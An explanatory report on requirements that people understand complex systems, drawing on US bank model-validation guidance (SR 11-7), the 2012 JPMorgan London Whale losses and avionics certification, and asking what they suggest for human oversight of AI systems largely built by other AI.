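# Requirements to understand complex systems in bank model validation and safety-critical software, and what they offer for overseeing AI built by AI

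## What it means to require that a complex system be understood

Several industries expect people to understand a complex system before they rely on it. US bank supervisors have told banks to document how their models work and where they fail. Aviation authorities want evidence of how a manufacturer developed and checked the software that helps fly an airliner, and nuclear regulators examine the people who run reactors. Each of these is an *understanding requirement*, meaning a rule or expectation that named people be able to explain a system's purpose, workings or limits before anyone relies on it.

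The same demand now comes up for artificial intelligence, because AI companies increasingly use their existing systems to build the next ones. If an AI system wrote its successor's code, prepared the training data and ran the training, what do people need to understand before they rely on the successor? And has any field managed to enforce a demand for such understanding?

The answer to the second question is a qualified yes for banks, aircraft and reactors, but closer to no for advanced AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) knew of no published assurance regime for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) with a rule, fixed in advance, that development can continue only if people prove they understand the work. They propose a regime in which an auditor would question the people responsible for a piece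 of research, who would have to answer without AI help. If they failed, the release of anything that depends on the work would be halted.

Bodkin and colleagues did find related requirements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems that their human overseers can understand, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Other rules require certified knowledge from reactor operators, or from the people responsible for medicines and financial statements. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the certification rules cover engineered systems based on well-understood theory, which today's AI lacks. That description fits reactors better than company accounts, but the contrast with AI is fair.

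### Purpose, workings and limits

"Understanding a system" can mean at least three things: knowing its purpose, its workings, or its limits. For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. The model's purpose might be to rank applicants for small consumer loans. Its workings are the facts about the borrower that go into the formula, how much each one counts, and the reasons to expect those facts to predict default. Its limits are the conditions under which the estimate goes wrong, which could include a recession if the bank fitted the formula to data from good years.

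The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked for all three in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The guidance called for model development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, and for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, its limitations and its assumptions.

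A person can have one kind of understanding without the others. A loan officer can use the default model sensibly while knowing only its purpose and limits. A programmer can explain every line of a program and still not foresee the input that breaks it. A user can lose track of the purpose of a model that works well. The agencies also warned that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misuse it, for example in a market its designers never had in mind.

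Knowing how a system works matters most when its future use will differ from past tests. Testing can reveal a good deal about a system's limits, and drug regulators approve some medicines on the strength of clinical trials even though nobody knows how they work. But a test gives evidence about the conditions the testers tried, while someone who knows why a system produces its outputs can also reason about conditions nobody tried. If the default formula depends heavily on steady employment, someone who reads it can predict trouble in a recession before one arrives, whereas a bank that has seen only the outputs may not find out until it loses money. This is a problem for modern AI, because its workings are what people understand least about it.

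### Who does the understanding

The builder, an independent reviewer, the user or the regulator might hold this knowledge. The builder normally understands the system best, but also has the most reason to think well of it. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks to treat a model's developer as an important source of information, but never as the sole or objective one. They were also wary of users, who are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. In the agencies' view, even when developers and users understood and accepted a model, the bank still needed criticism from reviewers with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed, which they called "effective challenge".

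A regulator's understanding of a system is often second-hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes how the agency handles airborne software. The applicant carries out the planned work, submits certain records and makes the rest available on request. The agency may choose to stay out of the detailed liaison with the applicant, who can then treat that part of the process as complete after producing the right records. In that case, the regulator has evidence that other people understood the software.

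A requirement can also test either individuals or a group. A reactor operator, for example, takes a licensing exam individually. Bodkin and colleagues think that standard is unreasonable for AI research, where many people contribute to one result. They would require only that at least one responsible person can explain each important aspect. If the expert on an important system leaves, they suggest giving the people still building on the work two months to recover the missing knowledge.

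AI-built systems disrupt this scheme because its first party, the builder, used to know the workings best and is now partly a machine. Bodkin and colleagues define whoever directed the work and accepted its results as accountable for all of it, however much of it an AI system did. An auditor then has to find out whether that person knows anything about how the system works.

### Verification and validation

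Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a thing meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, which checks that it suits its real purpose. Suppose a customer sends a carpenter a drawing of a wardrobe 210 centimetres tall. The carpenter builds it and verifies that it measures 210 centimetres. If the customer's bedroom ceiling is only 205 centimetres high, the wardrobe fails validation because the drawing was wrong, even though the carpenter made no mistake. Validation can also come earlier, since the customer could have measured the room before anybody cut any wood.

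Verification needs requirements precise enough to check the software against. Avionics developers also keep documented links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, a practice called traceability. Validation needs someone who knows what the system is for. Bankers, by contrast, use "validation" for the whole independent review of a model. One part of that review is "process verification", in which staff check that the model's components work as designed, that its input data are accurate and that nobody can alter the code without approval.

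Some tasks have no adequate specification. For example, nobody has written a complete set of rules for recognising a runway in a photograph, in every kind of weather and light. Developers instead collect examples and train a model to tell runways from everything else. This method is powerful, but it leaves verifiers without much of what they would normally check the system against.

### Written code and learned weights

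Suppose an engineer writes an instruction that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. Another engineer can read the instruction, find the requirement that explains the 500-foot figure, and change the figure. Even if the program is long and badly organised, somebody wrote each line for a purpose.

A neural network holds its behaviour in a different form. Its basic unit takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

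output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. A large network chains together enormous numbers of these units, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Before training, the weights are more or less random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error L between the actual output and the desired one, and works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

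new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The symbol η stands for a small step size. The program repeats this over a vast number of examples, and the numbers it ends up with are the *learned weights*. People chose the examples, the measure of error and the arrangement of the units, but they did not choose the weights.

A network trained on recorded flights might give the gear warning at the right moments, but an engineer who inspected it would find no number that means 500 feet. The rule, if there is one, is spread over many weights that also affect other behaviour. The engineer could follow every simple step of the arithmetic without being able to link it to a reason. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, in a 2025 passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, call the behaviour of such systems an emergent property, which designers did not express in code and which nobody can "(yet)" read off the tuned parameters.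 The "yet" alludes to interpretability, the research that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. That research has had partial successes, but it does not give engineers anything like a readable program.

A model's weights are just as opaque when people designed and coded it entirely by hand. Automation instead threatens people's understanding of the code, data and decisions that surround the weights, which they can in principle follow. The audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues reflect this distinction. They would require deep understanding of a contribution's architecture, its software and the process behind it, and good familiarity with the results. For the model's internals, they would require only as much understanding as the field as a whole has. This makes the audits feasible, but leaves unsolved the problem of understanding the weights, which existed before automation.

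### What counts as AI-built AI

An AI system is *AI-built* if other AI systems largely produced its design, code, training data or training. This work has been automated gradually, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how that happened at the company. Until 2023 people wrote the code. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and later handed whole files to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code. Agents now delegate hours of work to other agents, and by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

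By July 2025, developers were also using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held that month for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. One employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

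AI systems then began to design experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, compared with roughly 23% for two human researchers working for about a week, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Scribner reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments that AI systems run. The last step would be a system that designs and trains its own successor with no human direction, which Anthropic describes as still in the future.

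Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task and a person still makes the decisions. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that level 4 does not require the person to understand what they approve. The step from level 3 to level 4 may therefore matter more for an understanding requirement than the step from 4 to 5.

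*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several ways human understanding could erode: automated research might rest on mathematics that people find hard to follow, companies might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain might lose the hands-on knowledge of a codebase that lets them notice errors. Toner and colleagues add that people would probably have less to read and less time to read it.

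AI assistance at the lower levels of Epoch's scale is somewhat like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, a comparison that Toner and colleagues attribute to some less alarmed observers. Few programmers now read machine code, yet people can still govern software. But a programming language has a written definition, and the programmer still decides what the program does. A high-level request to an agent leaves many of those decisions to the agent, and a person who approves the result without studying it may never learn that there was a decision to make.

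### Guidance, accepted means of compliance and licences

Requirements to understand a system also differ in the consequences of ignoring them. *Supervisory guidance* is a supervisor's account of what it considers sound practice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17, replaced SR 11-7 and is the current US guidance on bank models. The OCC (2026) rescinded its own copy of SR 11-7. The agencies state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. They add in a footnote that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

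An *accepted means of compliance* is a method that an aviation authority will accept as a way of showing that software meets its safety regulations. It is more binding than advice but less binding than law. The FAA circular that recognises the industry standard DO-178C is not a regulation and nobody has to use it, but an applicant who chooses to must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) likewise lets applicants propose another method, provided that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. An applicant who departs from the standard therefore has the extra work of proving that the alternative is as good.

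A *licence* is permission that the law requires before an activity can take place. A regulator that is not convinced a reactor is safe can stop it from starting without showing that it is dangerous, and the operator loses money until the regulator is convinced. Of the three instruments, a licence therefore gives the applicant the strongest reason to explain the system properly. But a licence can still rest on shallow paperwork, and a bank with conscientious reviewers can learn a great deal about its models under guidance that nobody enforces.

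Several cases bear on whether these requirements could work for AI built by AI. The 2011 bank guidance put independent critics inside the firm, and JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses test that idea because the bank's own reviewers had approved a new risk model shortly before. Avionics certification offers traceability, and its rules for code generated by software tools make it the closest older precedent for machines that build software. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, a licensing decision depended on whether reviewers could satisfy themselves about the shutdown software. The remaining cases, which involve AI directly, are the European aviation regulator's unfinished rules for machine learning, AI developers' own reviews of AI-written work, and the 2026 bank guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

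## How the 2011 US bank guidance required models to be challenged

The Federal Reserve and OCC issued SR 11-7, a 21-page guidance document, on April 4, 2011. Their earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, but SR 11-7 also covered how banks build models, how staff use them and who is responsible for them. Levonian (2012), then a senior OCC official, said in *Op Risk Squared*, a speech to risk managers, that this broader view had gained influence since the financial crisis. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued its own version of the guidance in 2017. Banks and their service providers came to rely heavily on the guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

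### Error and misuse

The agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method or system that uses theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into numerical estimates. They wanted banks to validate all three parts of a model: the part that takes in data and assumptions, the part that turns them into estimates, and the part that reports the estimates in a form the business can use. An expert's judgement could be one of the inputs, as long as the output was a number. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, explained that a spreadsheet that only adds up known figures was not a model. Banks could decide for themselves which of their tools were models, and the handbook noted that some AI might meet the definition.

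Model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, has two main sources. Errors can enter a model at any point, through a bad theory, an unrepresentative sample, a numerical shortcut, a bug or poor data. Misuse of a sound model can be deliberate, as when a bank applies a mortgage model to a new kind of loan, but it can also happen gradually if the bank keeps using the model for ordinary mortgages while its customers change. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), added that people might misunderstand a model's limitations and assumptions.

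The guidance required understanding as well as accuracy mainly because banks can misuse models. A programmer can find a bug by studying the code, but whether a model suits a decision depends partly on what the decision-maker knows about it. The agencies also told banks to assess the combined risk from their models, because several models may share an assumption. If ten models assume that house prices will not fall across the whole country, they can all fail in the same month.

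### Incentives, competence and influence

The agencies' guiding principle for managing model risk was effective challenge, meaning independent criticism of models. Levonian described this as somebody having the job of trying to break the model and speaking up if it breaks. Challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and he thought that when challenge failed, one of these was generally missing.

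The agencies generally wanted models to be validated by people who had not built or used them and had no stake in whether they were approved. They suggested that banks tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews, and encourage staff to question decisions. Separate reporting lines could help, but the agencies wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. An organisation chart is therefore weaker evidence of independence than a record of the problems reviewers raised and what managers did about them.

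To be competent, a validator needed both technical skill and familiarity with the business that used the model. A statistician with no experience of lending might check all the algebra and still miss that brokers have learned which answers get an application approved. The agencies relied on a bank's internal auditors to assess validators' competence, objectivity and standing. A bank could hire outside validators, but someone inside the bank still had to be able to understand and evaluate their results.

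A validator's influence determines whether the bank acts on the problems they find. Validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to more senior people, and their own boss needed enough stature to get problems fixed. The agencies suggested that a bank could demonstrate this influence through a pattern of cases in which it changed a model, or the way it used one, because of validation.

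This is probably the most useful test in the document, because a bank with powerless reviewers would struggle to produce the cases. But a validator who never gets anything changed may have no power or may be reviewing good models, and one who wants to appear influential can insist on trivial changes. Somebody has to read the cases and judge whether the changes mattered, which takes some understanding of the models.

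### Why developers and users were not enough

The agencies did not want banks to exclude developers from validation. Levonian said the OCC often found developers best placed to do much of the work, since they tend to be competent and influential. Their incentives to challenge a model can be weaker, so he wanted an independent person to review whatever validation they did. The written guidance set out the same approach and added that the reviewer should carry out further checks. This is less strict than completely separating builders from critics, and it makes sense when few other people have the skill to examine a model.

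Users also have some advantages in challenging a model, because they see it in use and a manager who dislikes its results may force the developers to justify their assumptions. But the Federal Reserve and OCC expected little challenge from users whose results the model hardly affects, or when changing the model would be expensive or bad for their business. Users also concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own performance figures or pay, and they are less likely to object to an error in their favour.

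Suppose a trader can take larger positions when a model's estimate of possible losses is lower. The trader complains when the estimate is too high, which prompts the developers to investigate, but says nothing when it is too low. After a few years, the developers have corrected many of the overestimates and few of the underestimates, so the model has become more dangerous even though every complaint was justified. Good trading results can make this worse, because users may take them as proof that the model is sound. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 were an early test of whether a bank's independent reviewers could correct for such pressures.

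### Conceptual soundness

The agencies divided validation into three elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Evaluating conceptual soundness requires the most understanding of the model, because the validator has to judge whether its design makes sense.

A validator of the bank's default model described earlier would start with the developers' evidence for their choice of theory, variables, data and calculations, and compare those choices with published research and alternative approaches. The validator would ask, for example, whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own, and why the developers included length of employment but left out savings. The agencies accepted that modelling involves a good deal of judgement, but they wanted developers to exercise it systematically and write down their reasons.

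The validator would then carry out a *sensitivity analysis*, changing an input slightly to see how far the output moves. If a 1% rise in income takes the estimated chance of default from 4% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unexpected interactions. Stress tests with extreme values help to show where the model stops working. The agencies also wanted managers to have a clear plan for using the results, which might mean modifying the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or replacing it.

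Levonian gave examples from operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed computer systems. Banks commonly record only losses above some threshold, and that threshold can affect a model's results. He wanted challengers to ask whether the bank had chosen it after studying its effect, arbitrarily, or for convenience. When a bank borrows loss data from other firms, staff have to fit the other firms' categories to their own and rescale the amounts. Challengers can ask who made those decisions, what alternatives they considered, and how much the choice changed the answer. A validator can pursue these questions only if somebody remembers the decision or recorded it.

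### Ongoing monitoring

A model that made sense one year may not the next, so monitoring begins when a bank first uses a model for real business. Monitoring includes the process verification described earlier. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered spreadsheets and databases that users build themselves particularly prone to model risk.

Monitoring also includes *benchmarking*, the comparison of a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models. For example, a bank might compare a fast pricing model with a slower, more accurate one that it cannot run every day. If the two disagree, the bank should investigate, though the fault may lie in the benchmark. Agreement counts in the model's favour, but two models can also agree because they share a false assumption, and the agencies warned banks not to take too much comfort from a match.

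*Overrides*, the cases in which staff ignore or alter a model's output, are another source of evidence. If loan officers often reverse the default model's recommendation, and the loans they approve do better than the model predicted, they probably know something the model leaves out. The agencies told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track the results. This takes little effort and captures what users understand about a model's limits, but it depends on users knowing enough to disagree with the model.

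### Outcomes analysis and its limits

In outcomes analysis, staff compare a model's outputs with what actually happened. The best-known form is *back-testing*, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

A common example involves a bank's estimate of how much its trading positions could lose in a day. A 99% one-day estimate is a figure that losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model should therefore produce about 2.5 *exceedances*, or days on which the loss is larger than the estimate. But the actual number varies by luck. If the days are independent and each has a chance p of an exceedance, the probability of exactly k exceedances in n days is

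P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With n = 250 and p = 0.01, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceedances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more. If losses instead exceed the model's estimate on 3% of days, the expected number of exceedances is 7.5, but the same formula with p = 0.03 gives a 12.8% chance of four or fewer. A bank that rejects models with five or more exceedances would therefore reject about one in nine correct models and keep about one in eight models whose estimates are exceeded three times as often as they should be.

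The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank supervision. Figures from its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show that moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

| Reject the model at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a model with a true 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more exceedances | 91.9% | 0.05% |
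| 5 or more | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 77.9% |

With 1,000 trading days of data and a cut-off of 19 exceedances, both chances fall to about 1% by the same arithmetic. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the bank's positions and the markets may change a great deal in that time.

The difference between a 1% and a 3% rate can matter a lot. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) calculated that, if daily results follow a normal distribution, an estimate that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%.

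A supervisor could do the count with only a column of estimates and a column of trading results, without understanding the model or knowing its assumptions. The developers could not change the result by argument, so the count is a valuable check on a persuasive explanation of a bad model.

It also misses a great deal. A loss slightly above the estimate counts the same as one twenty times larger. Ten exceedances in a fortnight count the same as ten spread over a year, although the cluster may have a single cause, such as a sudden change in the markets. Results from a year of calm trading reveal little about how the model would perform in a crisis. A bank could even pass without a real model by reporting the same figure every day, if losses happened to exceed that figure about 1% of the time. The figure would be useless once the traders doubled their positions. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore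 told banks to look for clusters as well, and to compare losses with other points on the predicted distribution.

Levonian pointed out that operational-risk models often differ in their assumptions about whether different kinds of losses will occur together. Most of these assumptions give similar results for ordinary losses, where data are plentiful, and differ only for rare, extreme ones. He thought that comparing several models might be more informative than back-testing in such cases. For models that forecast many years ahead, the agencies suggested early-warning measures that begin soon after a bank introduces the model, in addition to the full back-test.

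The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision used the number of exceedances to decide when a bank must justify its model. Up to four in 250 days put a model in a green zone, where there is little reason for concern. With five to nine, the bank normally has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is fundamentally sound. At ten or more, supervisors presume that the model has a problem. The Committee listed possible causes of an exceedance, including an overseas office misreporting its positions, a computer dividing by the wrong number, unusual market behavior and bad luck. The count can't distinguish between these causes, so somebody who understands the model has to investigate.

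### Documentation for a stranger

The agencies required documentation that people unfamiliar with a model could understand. Such documentation would protect a bank when the developer left and give validators and supervisors something to examine. The agencies recognised that people who know a model well may see little value in writing about it, so they told banks to reward good documentation and to make developers responsible for producing it during development, when they can still remember why they made each choice.

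Banks were also expected to keep a model inventory listing each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. Validation reports needed a summary of the model's purpose and main limitations that a senior manager could follow without reading the mathematics.

The agencies did not require banks to test whether someone unfamiliar with a model could understand its documentation. A bank could have given the documentation to a competent outsider and asked them to predict how the model would respond to an unfamiliar case. Without a test like this, reviewers can mistake long documentation for clear documentation. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research avoid this weakness by questioning people directly.

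### Models whose code the bank cannot see

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors may refuse to reveal the code. The Federal Reserve and OCC applied the same principles to these models as to models built in-house, but let banks modify the process. Vendors were expected to supply evidence about the model's design and intended use, as well as its test results, limitations and assumptions. If a vendor withheld the code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The bank also had to check whether the vendor's data was representative of its own customers, justify any customisation, and compare the model's outputs with its own results.

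The agencies accepted evidence of how a vendor's model behaved in place of some knowledge of how it worked. They still wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract, and to plan for losing the model. Much depends on how honest and thorough the vendor is about the model's weaknesses, which it has an obvious reason to play down because it is trying to sell the model.

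### Permission to use a model, and the power to reject it

The riskier a model was, the more validation a bank was to do before first using it. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model.

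Sometimes a bank cannot finish validating a model before using it, for example because a product is too new to have produced any data. The agencies allowed the bank to use such a model if it documented the gap, told users and senior managers about it, and compensated with other controls. Risk-control staff could also grant temporary exceptions from the normal procedures, with limits such as a deadline for completing the validation.

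A bank could make a model's estimates deliberately cautious as a control, but the agencies warned that caution is hard to judge in a model that nobody has properly checked. Choosing an extreme value from a predicted range of losses does not help much if the whole range is wrong. A cautious adjustment can also become an excuse for not improving the model.

The bank made all these decisions. A supervisor could criticise a bank that handled them badly, but SR 11-7 did not itself require a bank to get official permission before using a model. Its safeguards therefore depended heavily on whether the bank's own reviewers were willing to stop a model that someone more powerful wanted to use.

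### Did the guidance become a checklist?

The agencies wrote that a community bank with a few moderately complex models might need to do much less than a large bank. PwC argues in *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026) that firms often had little room in practice to treat models differently, because examiners' feedback and norms tended to reinforce fixed validation cycles and fairly uniform documentation.

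The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but said that the review could simply affirm earlier validation work. The OCC later had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Some readers therefore seem to have taken the original text as less flexible than it was.

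The OCC's handbook for examiners also gives the complaint some support. It expanded 21 pages of guidance to more than 100, about half of them examination procedures, including a nearly 20-page questionnaire on internal controls. The handbook did tell examiners to take account of each bank's circumstances. But an examiner can check in a minute that a model has a recent validation report, and must learn how the model works to judge whether the validator asked good questions. Examiners with many models to get through will probably rely on the easier check.

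Critics also objected to the guidance's legal status and its cost. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review and overturn agency rules. That conclusion did not by itself make the guidance binding on banks. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the institute, a trade association for large banks, has complained that outdated supervisory frameworks delay AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity.

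Supervisors answered the complaint about paperwork by arguing that banks themselves benefit from good models. In a 2012 speech mostly about operational-risk models, Levonian described bankers who wanted to satisfy the regulators with as little work as possible. He thought this was a mistake, because a bank needs good models to decide how much to spend on things like backup systems and legal support, and a bad model can cost it money whether or not a regulator is watching. He also thought that effective challenge did not require a separate validation department. When the OCC (2011) announced the guidance, he had said that banks should treat model risk like any other risk, by identifying its sources, assessing its size and taking steps to control it.

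The Bank Policy Institute called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025, but senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed, according to Central Banking's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. They wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. Their jobs depend partly on such requirements, so they are hardly neutral, but they also know better than most whether a bank would listen to its validators if supervisors didn't require it. In 2026 the agencies nevertheless replaced the guidance with a looser version, which kept effective challenge as a principle.

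## How model validation failed at JPMorgan in 2012

In January 2012, less than ten months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new risk model for one unit of the bank. The unit's reported risk fell by half overnight. The bank later lost $6.2 billion on a portfolio that the model covered, and then discovered that one of the model's formulas divided by a sum instead of the average the developer had intended.

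Most of the detail comes from a January 2013 report by a task force of the bank's own managers and a 300-page report published that March by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank's account needs some caution. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force's view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched what Dimon had already concluded about himself. Senior managers also had a reason to emphasize the faulty model, because a bad formula is less embarrassing for them than a failure to supervise traders. But the subcommittee, which had the bank's emails and spoke to its regulators, gave a similar account of how the model came into use.

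### A portfolio over its limit

The model belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office held about $350 billion of mostly safe bonds at the end of 2011. It also held a portfolio of *credit default swaps*, contracts that work somewhat like insurance. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. The bank meant this portfolio to offset some of its losses if its borrowers defaulted, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014).

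In December 2011, Dimon and the chief financial officer told the office to shrink the portfolio because the bank was preparing for new international capital rules. The traders also had to limit the cost of doing so and preserve the chance of a profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt. Bruno Iksil, the senior trader, tried to meet these demands by buying more protection on risky companies, partly funding this by selling protection on safer ones. The portfolio tripled, from a net $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. His trades were big enough to move prices, and he became known as the London Whale.

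The bank limited its trading risk partly through *value-at-risk* (VaR), a loss estimate that banks back-test by counting how often losses exceed it. Losses should exceed a one-day 95% VaR on about one trading day in 20.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for four consecutive days and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, from $125 million to $140 million, according to the Senate report. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) later explained that the bank had raised the limit because it expected a lower VaR. So managers were relying on the new model to lower VaR before the reviewers had finished reviewing it.

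The office switched to the new model on January 30. The Senate report put the office's VaR at $132 million just before the change and $66 million just after, although the traders had not sold half their positions.

### The spreadsheets

The task force described the model in an appendix, which got more attention after Kwak (2013) wrote about it in *The Importance of Excel*. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data by hand from one to the next. The developer, a mathematician in London, had never built a VaR model before. The task force found that he had asked for more support than he got.

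The best-known error was in the calculation of how much certain market rates had moved. Suppose a rate rises from 2% to 3%. The developer meant to divide the change by the average of the two rates:

(3 − 2) / [(3 + 2) / 2] = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

(3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 1 / 5 = 0.20

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every movement and therefore the measured volatility, which is the typical size of the movements. Campbell (2016) concludes in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* that the error led the bank to understate its trading risk significantly.

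An error this large should show up quickly in back-testing. If daily results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the correct 95% VaR is about 1.645σ. A model that halves the volatility reports about 0.82σ, and losses would exceed that figure on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over 20 trading days, the bank should expect about four such losses instead of one. With a correct model, four or more would occur in only 1.6% of such periods.

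The formula error probably accounts for only part of the drop in VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The task force thought the error had likely lowered VaR but could not tell by how much. The spreadsheets also had other faults. Some instruments traded so rarely that the model used the same price for several days in a row, which made them look less volatile than they were.

The people whose job was to check the model looked at it and let the bank use it, which was a more serious problem than the use of Excel. Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) suggested that investigators should question Bill Gates, but Excel did the arithmetic it was given, and the developer could have made the same mistake in any programming language.

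### Why the reviewers approved it

The investment office wanted the new model, which would measure the office's own risk. It thought the old model was too conservative, and by January the new one also offered a way to get back under the limit without selling anything. The bank's Model Review Group was independent on the organisation chart, as the bank's slides said, but staff in the investment office pressed for a quick decision, and the task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result.

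The validators' competence is harder to fault. They rightly judged that a manual process was prone to error. But they concentrated on the model's methodology and on test results from the investment office, and they asked for only limited back-testing. They also didn't compare the new model's figures with the old model's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate.

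This was a bad argument, though a mathematically trained reviewer could easily accept it. The reviewers had studied a design, but the bank was about to rely on spreadsheets that might not match it. Under SR 11-7, banks were already expected to check both, and the guidance included a specific warning about spreadsheets that users build themselves. If the group had run the two models on the same positions, somebody would have had to explain why the risk had halved. Reading the formulas might have helped less, because the reviewers may have approved a version without the mistake. The task force could not establish when it entered the spreadsheet.

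The office's own risk staff were poorly placed to catch what the group missed. The task force found that there had long been too few of them and that some lacked the necessary skills.

The clearest failure was in the reviewers' use of their influence. They could have withheld approval until the investment office automated the calculation, but they approved the model with a plan to automate it later. The task force found that they had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time. Neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether it had. The reviewers learned only after the losses that the spreadsheets were still manual, as Hern (2013) recounts in *Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?*.

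### The losses and the model's withdrawal

JPMorgan had other measures of the portfolio's risk besides VaR, and some of them showed warning signs. In late February, one model put the worst loss the portfolio might suffer in a year at $6.3 billion. A senior risk officer in the investment office dismissed the results as "garbage", according to the Senate report. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012.

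Meanwhile, the traders were hiding some of their losses. Dealers quote a range of prices for credit derivatives, and many firms value their positions at the midpoint. Zeissler and colleagues describe how a junior trader instead used whichever end of the range was more favourable. Two internal reviews raised no objection to these valuations. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

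One limit did stop the trading. It capped how much the portfolio's value could change if every credit spread (the yearly cost of insuring against a default) widened by a tenth, for example from 2.00% to 2.20%. The portfolio breached this limit on March 22. Ina Drew, the head of the office, learned of the breach the next day and halted trading immediately, as Metrick (2019) recounts in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. But the bank still had to get rid of the positions, and other investors knew roughly what it held and traded against it.

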